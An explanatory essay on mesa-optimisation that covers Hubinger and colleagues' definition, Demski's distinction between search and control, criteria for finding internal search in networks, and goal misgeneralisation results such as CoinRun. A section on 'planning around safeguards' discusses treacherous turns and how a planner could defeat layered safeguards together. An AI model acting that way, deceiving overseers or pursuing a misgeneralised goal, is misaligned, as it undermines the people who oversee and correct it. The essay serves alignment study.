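# Mesa-search and mesa-control: whether a trained network searches or follows learned heuristics

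## What a learned optimiser is, and how the question arose

A mesa-optimiser is a trained machine-learning model that is itself an optimiser. Training is an optimisation process that adjusts a neural network until it scores well on a measure its developers chose. In principle, the trained network can pursue an objective too, and nothing guarantees that this objective matches the developers' measure. AI safety researchers took up the problem under this name in 2019, and soon disagreed about what has to happen inside a network for it to count as a mesa-optimiser.

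A chess program searches when it generates thousands of continuations, compares their scores and plays the best one. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without generating options; it turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm. In August 2020 Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, applied this distinction to trained networks. He used "mesa-search" for internal search in a trained model and "mesa-control" for steering by learned heuristics, which are rules stored during training that map a situation directly to a response. Either mechanism could make a network appear to pursue a goal.

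### Weights, activations and memory

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The adjustable numbers are the weights. The intermediate results, which the network computes afresh for each input, are the activations. During training a program measures how badly the network did on some examples (the loss, $L$), works out which way each weight would have to move to lower the loss, and moves all of them a small step in that direction:

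$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\eta$ for the step size. The procedure is called gradient descent. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, or "frozen", but the activations still change with every input. A network with frozen weights can therefore behave differently at the end of a task than at the start, and much of the 2020 debate was about how to describe this change.

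A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3, a forward pass takes the text so far and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A sampling step then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the next pass begins.

In reinforcement learning the training signal is a reward, a number that depends on how well the system's actions turned out. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions given what the system has observed. For many tasks the latest observation is not enough and the policy needs some record of earlier ones. A recurrent network keeps that record in a hidden state, a list of numbers of fixed length that the network rewrites at every step:

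$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Everything the network retains about the past has to fit into $h_t$. A transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most later language models, instead uses an attention mechanism that computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in the earlier tokens' contents, weighted by relevance. The whole history therefore remains available at every step, up to a maximum length (the context window).

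Meta-learning means training a network on a family of related tasks so that it picks up a new member of the family quickly. Its outer loop is the training that sets the weights, and its inner loop is whatever adaptation happens while the trained network works on a single task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reserves "in-context learning" for the inner loop, in which the model gets better at a task because the input contains examples of it. The examples don't change the weights. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also makes this point, but it swaps the labels and calls the pretrained model the inner loop.

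The inner loop need not resemble gradient descent. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of how people and neural networks combine concepts, points out that a procedure running in the activations can have its own learning rate and way of updating, as well as inductive biases (tendencies that determine what a learner infers when the data support more than one conclusion) that the outer loop lacks. So knowing how engineers trained a network is only a limited guide to how it adapts afterwards.

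### The 2019 definition

The term and its standard definition come from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it internally searches a set $A$ of candidates, such as outputs, plans, policies or strategies, for some $a$ with a high score $U(a)$, and if the objective function $U$ is explicitly represented inside the system. The search need not find the best candidate. Gradient descent meets the definition because it searches through possible settings of the weights, and a planning algorithm meets it too.

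The definition concerns the algorithm that a system runs, so good results are not enough to satisfy it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a bottle cap, an example from a 2018 essay by Daniel Filan. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm. The optimiser is the person who searched through possible designs and chose one that holds water. An ordinary image classifier is much like the bottle cap. Gradient descent optimised it to make few errors, but no one has reason to think that the classifier itself optimises anything.

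When training produces an optimiser, the training process is called the base optimiser, and its criterion is the base objective. The trained network is the mesa-optimiser, and the criterion it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. "Mesa", from the Greek, is a proposed opposite of "meta". A meta-optimiser sits one level above the base optimiser and tunes it, while a mesa-optimiser sits one level below. The term refers to the network as a whole, if it runs the right kind of algorithm, and not to a smaller agent inside it.

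Programmers write down the base objective. Nobody writes down the mesa-objective, which is just whatever happened to do well in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the case of a system that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The reward is

$$O_{\text{base}} = 1 \text{ if the system reaches a door, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

In those mazes a second objective fits the rewards exactly as well:

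$$O_{\text{alt}} = 1 \text{ if the system reaches something red, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the two objectives lead to different places. A network that had learned to seek red objects could cross the new maze skilfully and end up at one of them instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment problem" for the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

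Hubinger and colleagues use an analogy with evolution mainly to show that one optimiser can produce another, and they warn that it will fail under close scrutiny. Evolution selects organisms, roughly, for genetic fitness. Plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Humans do that too, but they also make plans towards their own goals, and some plan not to have children.

Hubinger and colleagues had no confirmed case of a learned optimiser in a neural network, only reasons to think one possible. They mention TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning system whose designers built in a tree search to help estimate how good its actions are. They suggest that training could find a similar algorithm unaided, given an expressive enough network, and cite experiments in which recurrent networks learned optimisation procedures. This supports the claim that a learned optimiser can exist, but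 provides very little evidence about how often training produces one.

In a February 2021 interview on his podcast AXRP, Filan asked Hubinger why a learned optimiser should be defined by its internals, which are hard to see, rather than by its behaviour. Gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour, Filan said, so a behavioural definition ought to be easier to reason about. Hubinger agreed about what gradient descent selects on, but replied that two networks can behave identically throughout training, one by searching and the other by using a collection of heuristics, and then behave differently in a situation that training did not cover. Behaviour in training therefore cannot show which kind of network you have. To work that out, you need to know which internal structures the training process favours, and that question only makes sense if "optimiser" names an internal structure.

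A drawback of the definition is that almost nobody could apply it to a real network at the time. Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. He guessed that it ran mostly on heuristics, with little search and no very coherent objective, even though it looked as if it were trying to win. When Filan asked how often trained networks are mesa-optimisers, Hubinger answered "I have no idea", and added that most current systems probably were not.

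The term "explicitly represented" needs careful interpretation even when a system's internals are visible. Filan described a program with a variable named as its utility, which holds the length of a path, and another named as its maximiser, which by a programmer's mistake holds a function that minimises. The program finds the shortest path, although its variables are named as if it were looking for the longest. Hubinger answered that the real objective is the negative of the labelled one. The objective that matters is the one the search uses, so a researcher who finds something in a network that looks like a goal still has to find out what the rest of the network does with it.

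Hubinger and colleagues care about search because they expect a searching system to have a coherent objective, one it keeps pursuing when circumstances change. In a footnote they call this a reasonable assumption but concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for such an objective. If it is not necessary, a network could be dangerous in the way they feared and still fall outside their definition. Demski (2019) questioned the definition in the same month, in *Selection vs Control*. It includes what he calls selection, which is optimisation by comparing options, but excludes control, the kind of optimisation a thermostat does. He thought both notions were meaningful and did not want to reserve the word "optimisation" for one of them.

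### Summer 2020

Two results made the question pressing a year later. Matt Botvinick, who directed neuroscience research at DeepMind, said in an interview that his group had trained recurrent networks by reinforcement learning on series of related tasks and found a second learning algorithm at work inside them. He said nobody had set out to produce it. A post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, reported this and drew more votes than almost any earlier post there. It listed three conditions that the researchers thought were sufficient for such an algorithm to emerge: the system has memory, reinforcement learning sets its weights, and its inputs come as a sequence of similar tasks. Readers were struck that the networks kept improving at a task after the researchers had frozen the weights. The post's author took this as tentative evidence that training has a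 strong tendency to produce mesa-optimisation.

This reading had a precedent in 2019, when Hubinger and colleagues described the same line of research as the closest that existing work had come to producing mesa-optimisers.

The other result was GPT-3, which OpenAI researchers tested with no worked examples of a task (zero-shot), with one (one-shot), and with as many as fitted into the context window, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that, across 42 benchmarks, few-shot performance rose faster with model size than zero-shot performance did. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the gains from examples were modest: GPT-3 scored 81.5 zero-shot, 84.0 one-shot and 85.0 few-shot. It could do most of the task without examples, which leaves open whether the examples taught it something or only made clear what the task was. On some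 other tasks, few-shot performance was poor even at GPT-3's size.

Then a commenter under the Botvinick post objected that none of this was evidence of search. The trained policy might simply repeat the best-rewarded choice from the last ten steps nine times in ten, and otherwise choose at random. Such a policy improves with experience while its weights stay frozen, and it never lists possible actions and scores them. Another reader added that any good policy for such tasks has to depend on past rewards, so competent training was bound to produce a policy that did, and nobody should have been surprised.

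The first objection seems right regardless of what the networks had learned, because the 2019 definition concerns a network's internals, and improvement with frozen weights is evidence only of how it behaves. Hubinger made the same point on AXRP some months later. He thought this kind of research was the closest to what he and his co-authors had in mind, but he could not say whether the networks were searching, because nobody could look inside them and check.

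Demski replied on 18 August 2020 with "Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control", which the forum files under *Selection vs Control*, after his essay of the previous year. He granted that the kind of mesa-optimisation that had excited people could be very like a thermostat. So the question became whether a trained network that pursues an objective does so by search or by learned heuristics, and whether a network that uses heuristics is any less worrying. He doubted that it was, if the heuristics amount to a learning algorithm that can adapt to new situations. He used a third term, mesa-learner, for a network that contains such an algorithm.

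He was also puzzled by an inconsistency. When a reinforcement-learning system kept improving with frozen weights, people took this as a sign of inner optimisation, but they mostly did not when GPT-3 did the same. He did not think the harmless sound of text prediction justified the difference. He took more seriously the possibility that GPT-3 was only recognising tasks it had already learned, and he thought the same might be true of the recurrent networks. His post originally called the Botvinick result significant evidence that mesa-optimisation is common, but he later changed this to a small amount of evidence. Even so, he came away expecting inner alignment problems to be frequent, because of the thinking the argument had made him do.

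Commenters on his post disagreed about whether GPT-3's memory limits what it can learn in context compared with a recurrent network. GPT-3 carries no hidden state from one token to the next, so it has to reconstruct anything it has "learned" from the text each time. Commenters also asked whether a network that makes a random choice and keeps it in its hidden state can do something that a network with only the visible history cannot.

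## Selection and control: what counts as search

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski explains selection and control with a central example of each, without formally defining either. He places some other systems in between and tries criteria for telling the two apart. None of the criteria satisfied him, but they still matter because anyone who claims to have found search inside a trained network has to rely on some criterion, and the obvious ones fail on cases he had already considered.

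### Simulated annealing and the heat-seeking missile

Simulated annealing, Demski's central example of selection, is a standard algorithm for problems with too many possible answers to check one by one. Suppose a courier has twenty stops and wants a short round trip. The algorithm starts with some order of the stops, swaps two of them and measures the new trip. If the new trip is shorter, the algorithm keeps the swap. If it is longer by an amount $\Delta$, the algorithm still keeps the swap with probability

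$$e^{-\Delta/T}$$

The temperature $T$ starts high and falls during the run, so the algorithm accepts many bad swaps early on and hardly any by the end. Accepting some bad swaps stops it from settling too soon on an order that no single swap can improve. After many thousands of tries it outputs one order, which the courier then follows.

The algorithm can construct any order of the stops directly and measure its length. The length of a route doesn't depend on which routes the algorithm measured before. Only the final output matters, because nobody drives the routes it rejects. The simplest process of this kind is a filter, which accepts some items and rejects the rest, but it runs only once. Natural selection is much more powerful because it repeats the filtering over many generations.

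Demski's central example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It has sensors and can steer, but it flies only one path, so it can't try several and keep the best. It receives some feedback during the flight, but the full result comes only when it is too late to change anything. Each turn also affects which turns are possible later. The other paths it could have flown are only counterfactuals.

### From the thermostat to the chess program

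A bottle cap has no sensors or means of steering, so it doesn't represent or compare anything. A thermostat has a sensor and a switch. Real thermostats also represent their target by storing the chosen temperature as a setting, and they compare the measured temperature with it. But a thermostat never compares "heating on" with "heating off" by predicting what the room would be like in each case. Demski adds that a device of this type could have many sensors and many kinds of correction, with no single part storing the target.

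*Selection vs Control* describes plants as something like very complex thermostats. They achieve complicated results in complicated surroundings, although nothing in them seems to represent the outcome, and they don't compare alternative ways of growing.

A guided missile can carry a simple model of the world, which it uses to track the target. It then represents both its situation and its objective. On Demski's account, a formula turns the estimated positions into a steering command, so the missile doesn't try out manoeuvres in the model. He said he was not sure whether actual missiles work this way. Such a missile falls outside the 2019 definition of an optimiser even though it steers by an explicit objective.

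A chess program represents the board, the rules and some measure of how good a position is, and it compares possible moves. It is also a controller, because it must play one move at a time and can't take a move back.

Under the 2019 definition, the line falls between the missile and the chess program. Demski thought that systems start to look like agents somewhere below that line. In either case, the missile is the most useful example for thinking about trained networks, because it represents a goal without searching for ways to reach it. Finding a goal represented inside a network is therefore not enough to show that the network searches.

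### Searches inside controllers, and controllers inside searches

A chess program playing an opponent is a controller with one game to win, but it chooses each move by running a selection process over imagined continuations. Demski calls this the best known way to build a very powerful controller. The search succeeds if it finds a line that the program's own model rates highly, while the controller succeeds only if that line works against the real opponent. A program with a bad model can therefore search flawlessly and still lose. This is why Demski compares the distinction to the one between map and territory, and why he gets annoyed when people confuse selection with control.

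A search can also run first and produce a controller. For example, engineers train a network to control a robot by running gradient descent in a physics simulation, where mistakes do little harm. Natural selection produced plants in a similar way, but with real plants instead of simulated ones.

Choosing which candidate to try next in an efficient search is also a control problem, because the search follows a single path through the space of candidates and can't recover the computing time each try uses. Simulated annealing handles this crudely, by making a small change to the current candidate. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms build a model of where good candidates lie and use it to pick new ones. When a single test takes a lot of computing time, it may even be worth running a second search inside the controller to plan a series of tests in advance.

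A trained game-playing network could have all of these layers. Gradient descent selects its weights, the resulting policy controls play, the policy might search over moves, and learned heuristics might determine which moves it searches. Finding heuristics in a network therefore doesn't rule out search.

### Where the criteria fail

The quality of feedback is related to the distinction between selection and control, but doesn't reliably separate them. Simulated annealing gets an exact score for every option it tries, while the missile gets only indirect evidence. If evaluating options took no computation, a process could check all of them and output the best. The more computation each evaluation takes, the fewer options it can check. When it can't check any, it has to output one option unchecked and do everything possible to make it good, which is pure control. But some searches have poor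 feedback. Gradient descent usually estimates the loss from a small sample of the training data. A chess program can't measure directly how good a move is, so it looks for good replies to the move, then good replies to those, and uses rough estimates where it stops. Demski counts both as selection. Accurate feedback doesn't make a process selection either, since a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller.

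A reader of the essay objected that Demski had the relationship backwards, because engineers resort to search when they can't do control theory. If a hot tub is too cold, they already know the best action is to leave the heater on until the water is warm, so they don't need to try out patterns of switching it on and off. Demski agreed with most of this, but pointed out that search works best in a game like chess, where the rules are fully known and nothing is hidden. So how much is known about a problem doesn't separate search from control either.

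Another possible criterion is whether choices affect later choices, as they do for the missile but not for the courier's algorithm. The multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts, is a counterexample. Pulling a lever doesn't change the machines, so every option stays open and is as good as before. Demski still calls this a control problem, because the player really receives each payout. Trying an unfamiliar machine yields information, but the player gives up whatever they would have won on the machine that looks best so far.

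This suggests a criterion based on what counts as success. In offline optimisation only the end result matters, so useless steps do no harm if the last one is good, whereas in online optimisation every step counts. A company would hesitate to run gradient descent on a network already serving customers, because performance can get much worse before it gets better. Demski thought this was the best criterion so far, but gave evolution as a counterexample. He regards it as an obvious case of selection, although it never stops to deliver a final output. The counterexample only works for people who already classify evolution as selection. One reader did not, and listed ways evolution looks like control: its feedback is poor, it can't go back, it can't reach most possible organisms, and it has no map.

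Demski's last proposal treats selection and control as two ways of viewing the same system, rather than two kinds of object. Calling something a selection process means claiming that it internally has options, tries them and evaluates them, while calling it a controller only describes how effective it is at what it does. Researchers view a learning algorithm from outside when they ask how well its single final output does on new data, and they view a controller from inside when they look for the parts that correspond to beliefs, goals and plans. A game-playing program needs both views. Demski was still somewhat confused about the whole issue at the end of the essay.

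The last of these four proposals is the most helpful for trained networks. Every network that acts in an environment is a controller when viewed from outside, so we can tell whether it also searches only by examining its internals.

### Optimisation in bits, and a small maze

Demski's essay starts from a measure of optimisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had proposed. It asks how small a target a process hits. If $A$ is the set of options, $U$ scores them and the process picks $a$, its optimisation power in bits is

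$$-\log_2 \frac{|\{x \in A : U(x) \ge U(a)\}|}{|A|}$$

The fraction is the share of options that are at least as good as the one chosen. A fraction of 1/2 gives 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, and 1/1,024, the single best of 1,024 options, gives 10 bits.

The example maze has sixteen points, with the start at A and the goal at P. Lines mark open passages between neighbouring points, and walls block the rest.

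```
A---B   C   D
    |
E   F---G   H
    |   |
I   J   K   L
    |   |
M   N   O---P
```

Without walls, a shortest path from A to P takes three steps right and three steps down in some order, so there are $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ of them. The walls leave only one open: A, B, F, G, K, O, P. A wall between N and O blocks the branch through J and N. Finding the one open path among the 20 corresponds to $-\log_2(1/20) \approx 4.3$ bits.

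A walker could get through this maze by following a stored route, "right, down, right, down, down, right". Or it could apply the rule "right until blocked, then down" at every point. Or it could search by generating all 20 orders of three rights and three downs, checking each against a map of the maze, and outputting the one that gets through. The maze can then be changed in two ways. The first change opens a passage from B to C, a dead end. The second closes that passage again and moves the goal from P to N.

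| | Maze as drawn | New dead end at C | Goal moved to N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored route | reaches the goal | reaches the goal | ends at P |
| Rule | reaches the goal | gets stuck at C | ends at P |
| Search | reaches the goal | reaches the goal | reaches the goal, once it has the new target |

In the maze as drawn, the walker takes the same path, worth 4.3 bits, whichever method it uses, so the method cannot be inferred from the behaviour or the number of bits. Only the rule fails at the dead end, because it reacts to the open passage at B. The stored route still works because it ignores its surroundings. When the goal moves, the search generates the four possible orders of one move right and three moves down and finds the one that is open, A, B, F, J, N, which is worth 2 bits.

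A system that adjusts to a new goal isn't necessarily searching, because a rule can take the goal as an input, as the missile's formula does, without comparing any options. A thermostat, for example, adjusts to a new goal whenever somebody turns the dial.

The number of bits also depends on which options are counted. If the options are all $2^6 = 64$ sequences of six steps right or down, including those that run off the grid, the same path is worth 6 bits. If steps left and up are allowed too, there are 4,096 sequences and the path is worth 12 bits. The research group Dovetail measures optimisation in bits only where there is a probability measure over the possible states. It uses "optimisation power" for the amount of optimisation per unit of time, which suggests that the vocabulary hasn't settled. A selection algorithm supplies its own set of options, but for a controller somebody has to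 decide what else could have happened. Demski therefore thinks that any judgement of a controller's optimisation power is very subjective.

### Other ways of drawing the line

In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that what matters is whether the options being searched are in the world or in a representation of it. In his example, someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that does not outweigh a reference weight. They can search in the territory by using a balance scale to test each rock in turn, discarding it if it is heavier than the reference and otherwise keeping the heavier of that rock and the best one so far. Or they can search in a map by weighing every rock, entering the weights in a spreadsheet, and running the same algorithm on the numbers.

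The map takes more work to make and can go wrong in more ways. The scale may drift, or the person may lose track of which rock belongs to which number. But they can draw it before they know the task, and reuse it for other tasks. Wentworth thinks this is usually what people have in mind when they contrast selection and control, since an objectively defined set of alternatives exists only in a model.

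Wentworth's own example shows that his distinction differs from Demski's. Someone who compares real rocks one by one on a balance and picks the best is doing selection in Demski's sense, but without a map. One reader objected that a spreadsheet is a physical thing too, so the only difference is where the information sits. Another complained that Wentworth had not explained what "search" means in either the map or the territory. Both objections seem fair, but his distinction does help with trained networks. A network that tries several actions in the world and then repeats the most successful one is searching in the territory at most. To search internally, it must compare options in its activations before it acts.

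Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system by its behaviour, without reference to its internal workings. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting states (the basin of attraction) towards a much smaller set of target states, even if disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, but a satellite doesn't because it stays in its new orbit after a push. Nor does a capped bottle of water, because the water starts in the target states and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. A tree is a very robust optimising system, because it can grow a new trunk after being cut at the base.

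He also gives the example of a short program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent on $(x^2-2)^2$. Starting from $x = 1$ with a step size of 0.001, the slope is $-4$, so the first step moves the estimate to 1.004, and further steps bring it to 1.41421356. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program still arrives at the same answer. Most people would call the program a search algorithm, but it holds only one estimate at a time and corrects it whenever it is off, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room.

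Flint's criterion distinguishes cases that the measure in bits did not. Suppose someone moves the walker from F to K halfway through the original maze. The rule still takes it to P, through O. The next move in the stored route is "right", which takes the walker into a wall. The search also fails unless it runs again from K, because a finished plan is itself a stored route. The criterion can't distinguish a robust set of heuristics from a robust planner, and Flint didn't design it to.

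Flint describes systems in three further ways. Robustness is the range of disturbances a system can absorb. Duality is the degree to which a system separates into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. A robot and the vase it moves are easy to tell apart, but a tree has no such division. Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. A tiny change to the right memory cells can do this for the robot, but no tiny change can do it for the ball in the valley.

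*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) describes a problem with applying Flint's definition to the computation inside a network. An image classifier takes in an enormous variety of images and reduces each one, layer by layer, to a single label. This process goes from a wide range of states to a small set, but it isn't what people worry about when they talk about mesa-optimisation.

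Beren Millidge makes a different distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, using terms from Bayesian statistics. A direct optimiser looks for the output that maximises some objective on the case at hand, as a reinforcement learning planner does when it picks actions by assessing the value of particular sequences of events. An amortised optimiser learns a mapping from inputs to solutions, so it does the heavy computation in advance and then applies the mapping to each new input. In the maze, the search is direct, while the stored route and the rule would be amortised if a training process had found them.

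A commenter on the post gave an example from language models. Suppose developers have a reward model, a second network that scores answers. They can have the language model write sixteen answers and return the highest-scoring one, which is direct optimisation. Or they can use the scores as a reward in training, so that the model's first answer tends to be a good one, which is amortised optimisation. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined the two by using learned networks to suggest moves and judge positions for a tree search.

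Another reader remarked that a direct optimiser sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimiser in the 2019 sense. The two are that similar, but Millidge's terms also apply to the process that made the network. Ordinary training is amortised, so the question about mesa-search is whether it has produced a network that optimises directly when it runs. An amortised network isn't necessarily a controller, since an image classifier is amortised but doesn't steer anything.

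### Search without a list of candidates

In all of these accounts, search means trying out complete answers. NicholasKees and janus, who wrote their essay at the AI safety company Conjecture, think people seldom search this way. They count narrowing $2^N$ candidates down to one as $N$ bits of optimisation, and ask where those bits come from. Going through the candidates is one source, and compressing the problem is another. Strong chess players remember a board as a few familiar groups of pieces, an advantage they lose when the pieces are placed at random. Thinking in such groups leaves fewer possibilities to consider. People also search over constraints. A player under threat looks for the threat first, because every workable plan has to deal with it. Someone planning a long journey can decide early that they need a flight, almost regardless of the destination.

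Someone who looks inside a network for a list of complete moves or plans could therefore miss a search whose candidates are threats, subgoals or groups of moves.

Wentworth goes further in a passage quoted at length in *Searching for Search (old)*, an early draft of the essay. He defines a general search process as anything that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Listing actions and evaluating their consequences is the brute-force version, and he thinks more advanced methods do little of it. On this view, search requires generality but not comparing options. A reader of Demski's essay gave the example of a program that takes a convex (bowl-shaped) function, differentiates it and solves algebraically for the point where the slope is zero. The program finds the exact optimum of any function of that type without ever considering a second candidate. It counts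 as search if search means solving problems from a broad class, but not if search means generating and comparing candidates.

The narrower meaning is better for a dispute about search and heuristics. If any sufficiently general problem-solver counted as a searcher, a flexible enough set of heuristics would count too, leaving nothing to dispute. The drawback is that some very capable systems don't count as searchers under the narrower meaning.

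Some tasks don't require comparison. The early draft gives the example of a hill with a single peak, where walking uphill always works. It contrasts this with finding an input that produces a required output from a cryptographic hash function (a scrambling function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse). A failed guess gives no information about which input to try next, so the only option is to try one after another. Mazes lie in between, because they have plenty of structure but it is hard to know early on whether a passage leads to the exit.

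### What an observer would have to find

A mesa-searcher is a trained model that reaches its outputs by internal search. It generates several options in its activations, evaluates them and uses the result to choose its output. A mesa-controller is a trained model that steers towards an outcome by learned heuristics, without internal search. This definition excludes internal search so that no model is both a mesa-searcher and a mesa-controller, since a chess program is also a controller in Demski's original sense. In a discussion of the term, a reader suspected that "mesa-controller" just meant "competent policy", and that searching was something competent policies sometimes do. Demski replied that he wanted to leave out systems that take nothing beyond the current answer into account. Some models, such as ordinary image classifiers, are neither mesa-searchers nor mesa-controllers.

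To call a network a mesa-searcher, an observer would need to find the following inside it:

1. Representations of at least two different options, including some that the network goes on to reject. They may be moves, plans, subgoals or constraints.
2. A computation that evaluates those options by what they would lead to or by how well they meet some criterion.
3. A causal link from the evaluations to the output. If the observer lowers the value of the winning option and leaves everything else alone, the network should switch to another one.

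If a network represents its goal separately, and editing that representation redirects the network, that is good evidence of search. NicholasKees and janus expect any general-purpose search to have such a representation, because it has to take its goal as an input to handle many problems. The representation isn't proof of search, since the missile could have one too.

Some findings resemble search but are not enough to establish it. If scoring every possible next token counted as search, every language model and classifier would be a searcher by construction. To count, the scores would have to come from an earlier comparison of what the options lead to. Representing one future state is also insufficient. A network might predict its own next few moves because learned heuristics make them predictable, without having considered any others. The early draft of *Searching for Search* adds that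 a represented future matters only if it causally affects the action.

Researchers usually look for such representations with a probe, a small model trained to read some feature off a network's activations. NicholasKees and janus discuss a study in which probes on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, could predict concepts such as king safety. The probe might instead have picked up the number of pieces, which correlates with king safety. Even if the network does represent king safety, it may use that representation for something else, or not at all. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and watching what the network does, but features overlap, so it is hard to change how the network represents king safety without altering much else.

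Negative results are even weaker evidence. If a probe finds no candidate moves, the network may still represent them in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

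## Whether a model must search to be dangerous

A co-author of the 2019 paper replied to Demski's complaint by explaining why its definition covered only systems that search. A searcher given an input very unlike those in training will still pick an output that scores well on its objective, because that is how searching works. A controller seems more likely to stop working on such an input, like the walker whose rule got stuck at the new dead end. If so, a controller with wrong rules mostly breaks down in new circumstances, while a searcher with a wrong goal keeps pursuing it competently.

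The co-author had "fairly low confidence" in this argument and thought it plausible that a system could behave coherently across a very wide range of situations without selecting anything. Because behaviour causes the damage, the co-author wanted a distinction based on behaviour alone, but the co-author and their collaborators on the paper had not found one. The argument also depends on the searcher's model of the world still working when circumstances change. If the model fails, the searcher can break down too.

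Demski agreed, also with low confidence, that a controller was more likely to become incoherent. But he thought a network that steers by a formula, like his guided missile, might stay coherent without search. The co-author doubted that formulas could do harder jobs, such as guiding a rocket that has to pick a good target in an area by itself and evade countermeasures on the way. Demski found this possible but "extremely unclear", because nobody had said how sophisticated an algorithm can get before it counts as search.

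### Planning around safeguards

Search might also make deception possible. A treacherous turn happens when a system that appeared aligned changes its behaviour once it has a good opportunity. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski suggested that a system which plans explicitly could arrive at a treacherous turn by reasoning, while a powerful controller might be severely misaligned but would not plan one. He added that nobody understood mesa-optimisers well enough to be confident about this.

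A commenter on Matthew Barnett's *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) used three prisoners to show why planning matters. Alice thinks about escaping all day. Bob lives like any other prisoner for 23 hours a day and works on his escape for one. Carol never thinks about it, although she would walk out if she found a door open. The prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all five fail for Carol is

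$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

so the prison holds her with 99.999% certainty. This calculation is no use for Alice or Bob, because they will look for a way to make all five layers fail at once. Alice will find one sooner, but not enormously sooner.

The commenter concluded that a system can be dangerous even if explicit optimisation accounts for only a small share of its behaviour, as long as that share serves a wrong goal. This seems to me the best reason to care about search, because developers who stack several imperfect safeguards rely on them failing independently, and a planner can make them fail together.

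### Wrong goals without search

Barnett himself argues the opposite. In an environment he designed, a network earns reward by opening chests, which requires keys. As long as keys are scarce, going to the nearest key is a good way to earn reward. He imagines a small feedforward network (one with no memory, which passes each input straight through to an output) that moves along a wall until a key is in sight and then moves towards the key. The network selects only at the last layer, where it outputs the action with the highest score. Everything before that is a heuristic, though an observer might think the network was searching for the plan that yields the most keys. In a maze with plenty of keys and few chests, it would keep fetching keys it didn't need.

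Barnett recommends describing such failures as "malign generalization", in which a system trained on one objective brings about something else in deployment, with a result so bad that its developers would have preferred it to fail completely. The term doesn't require the system to search. He adds that humans, the standard example of mesa-optimisers, hardly meet the 2019 definition themselves. People usually consider at most three or four alternatives when they make a decision, so heuristics have already ruled out most of the options, and he sees little reason to believe that the brain scores the remaining few against an explicit objective function. If humans aren't mesa-optimisers and are still dangerous, a system can be dangerous without being one.

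A reader replied that the 9/11 attackers must have searched explicitly for a plan, and asked for a realistic case of harm without explicit optimisation. Barnett admitted that he had not argued the point adequately. The prisoner example also weakens his argument, since people who do very little explicit planning can still do their worst damage through the planning they do.

He supplied an example a few weeks later in *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020). Suppose developers train a network to land a spacecraft in a simple simulator, and the landing pad is red in every training run. What really marks a pad is a flag on either side, but the network learns to go by colour. Barnett writes out what it might have learned:

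| Where the red ground is | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

If the lander then meets a red crater and a blue landing pad, it steers competently into the crater without comparing any options. It locates the red ground correctly, so it has made no factual mistake that learning more about the world would fix. Barnett conceded that landing safely in a crater is hardly a catastrophe, and suggested imagining a vehicle that drives off into the crater when it should have waited for instructions.

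The lander also meets a condition that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had proposed for harmful failures. As quoted in *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, he argues that gradient descent can make a model's behaviour intelligent only where training exercises it. A harmful failure must therefore use abilities the model used in training, under conditions that make them go wrong. The lander's control of its thrusters is such an ability, because it used them on every training flight. But the argument also implies a limit on what heuristics can do. The lander can reach the wrong place only by flying as it did in training, whereas a model that had learned to search could use that ability to produce plans that never came up in training.

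Researchers have since found this kind of failure in trained agents. DeepMind (2022) calls it goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its capabilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This can happen even when the developers specified the reward correctly. In DeepMind's example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training it shared the environment with an expert that did so, and it learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot.

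Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from ordinary failure using CoinRun, a platform game in which the player has to reach a coin. When they changed the contrast of the images, the agent could no longer play properly, which is a failure of capability. When they moved the coin from the end of the level, where it had always been in training, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and missed the coin. The agent was still capable, but it behaved as if it had the wrong goal.

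We can't tell from either result whether the agents searched. Following a leader and running to the right are both easy to do with simple rules, so I would guess that they didn't. But the results show that we can observe the failure and test for it without knowing whether the agents searched.

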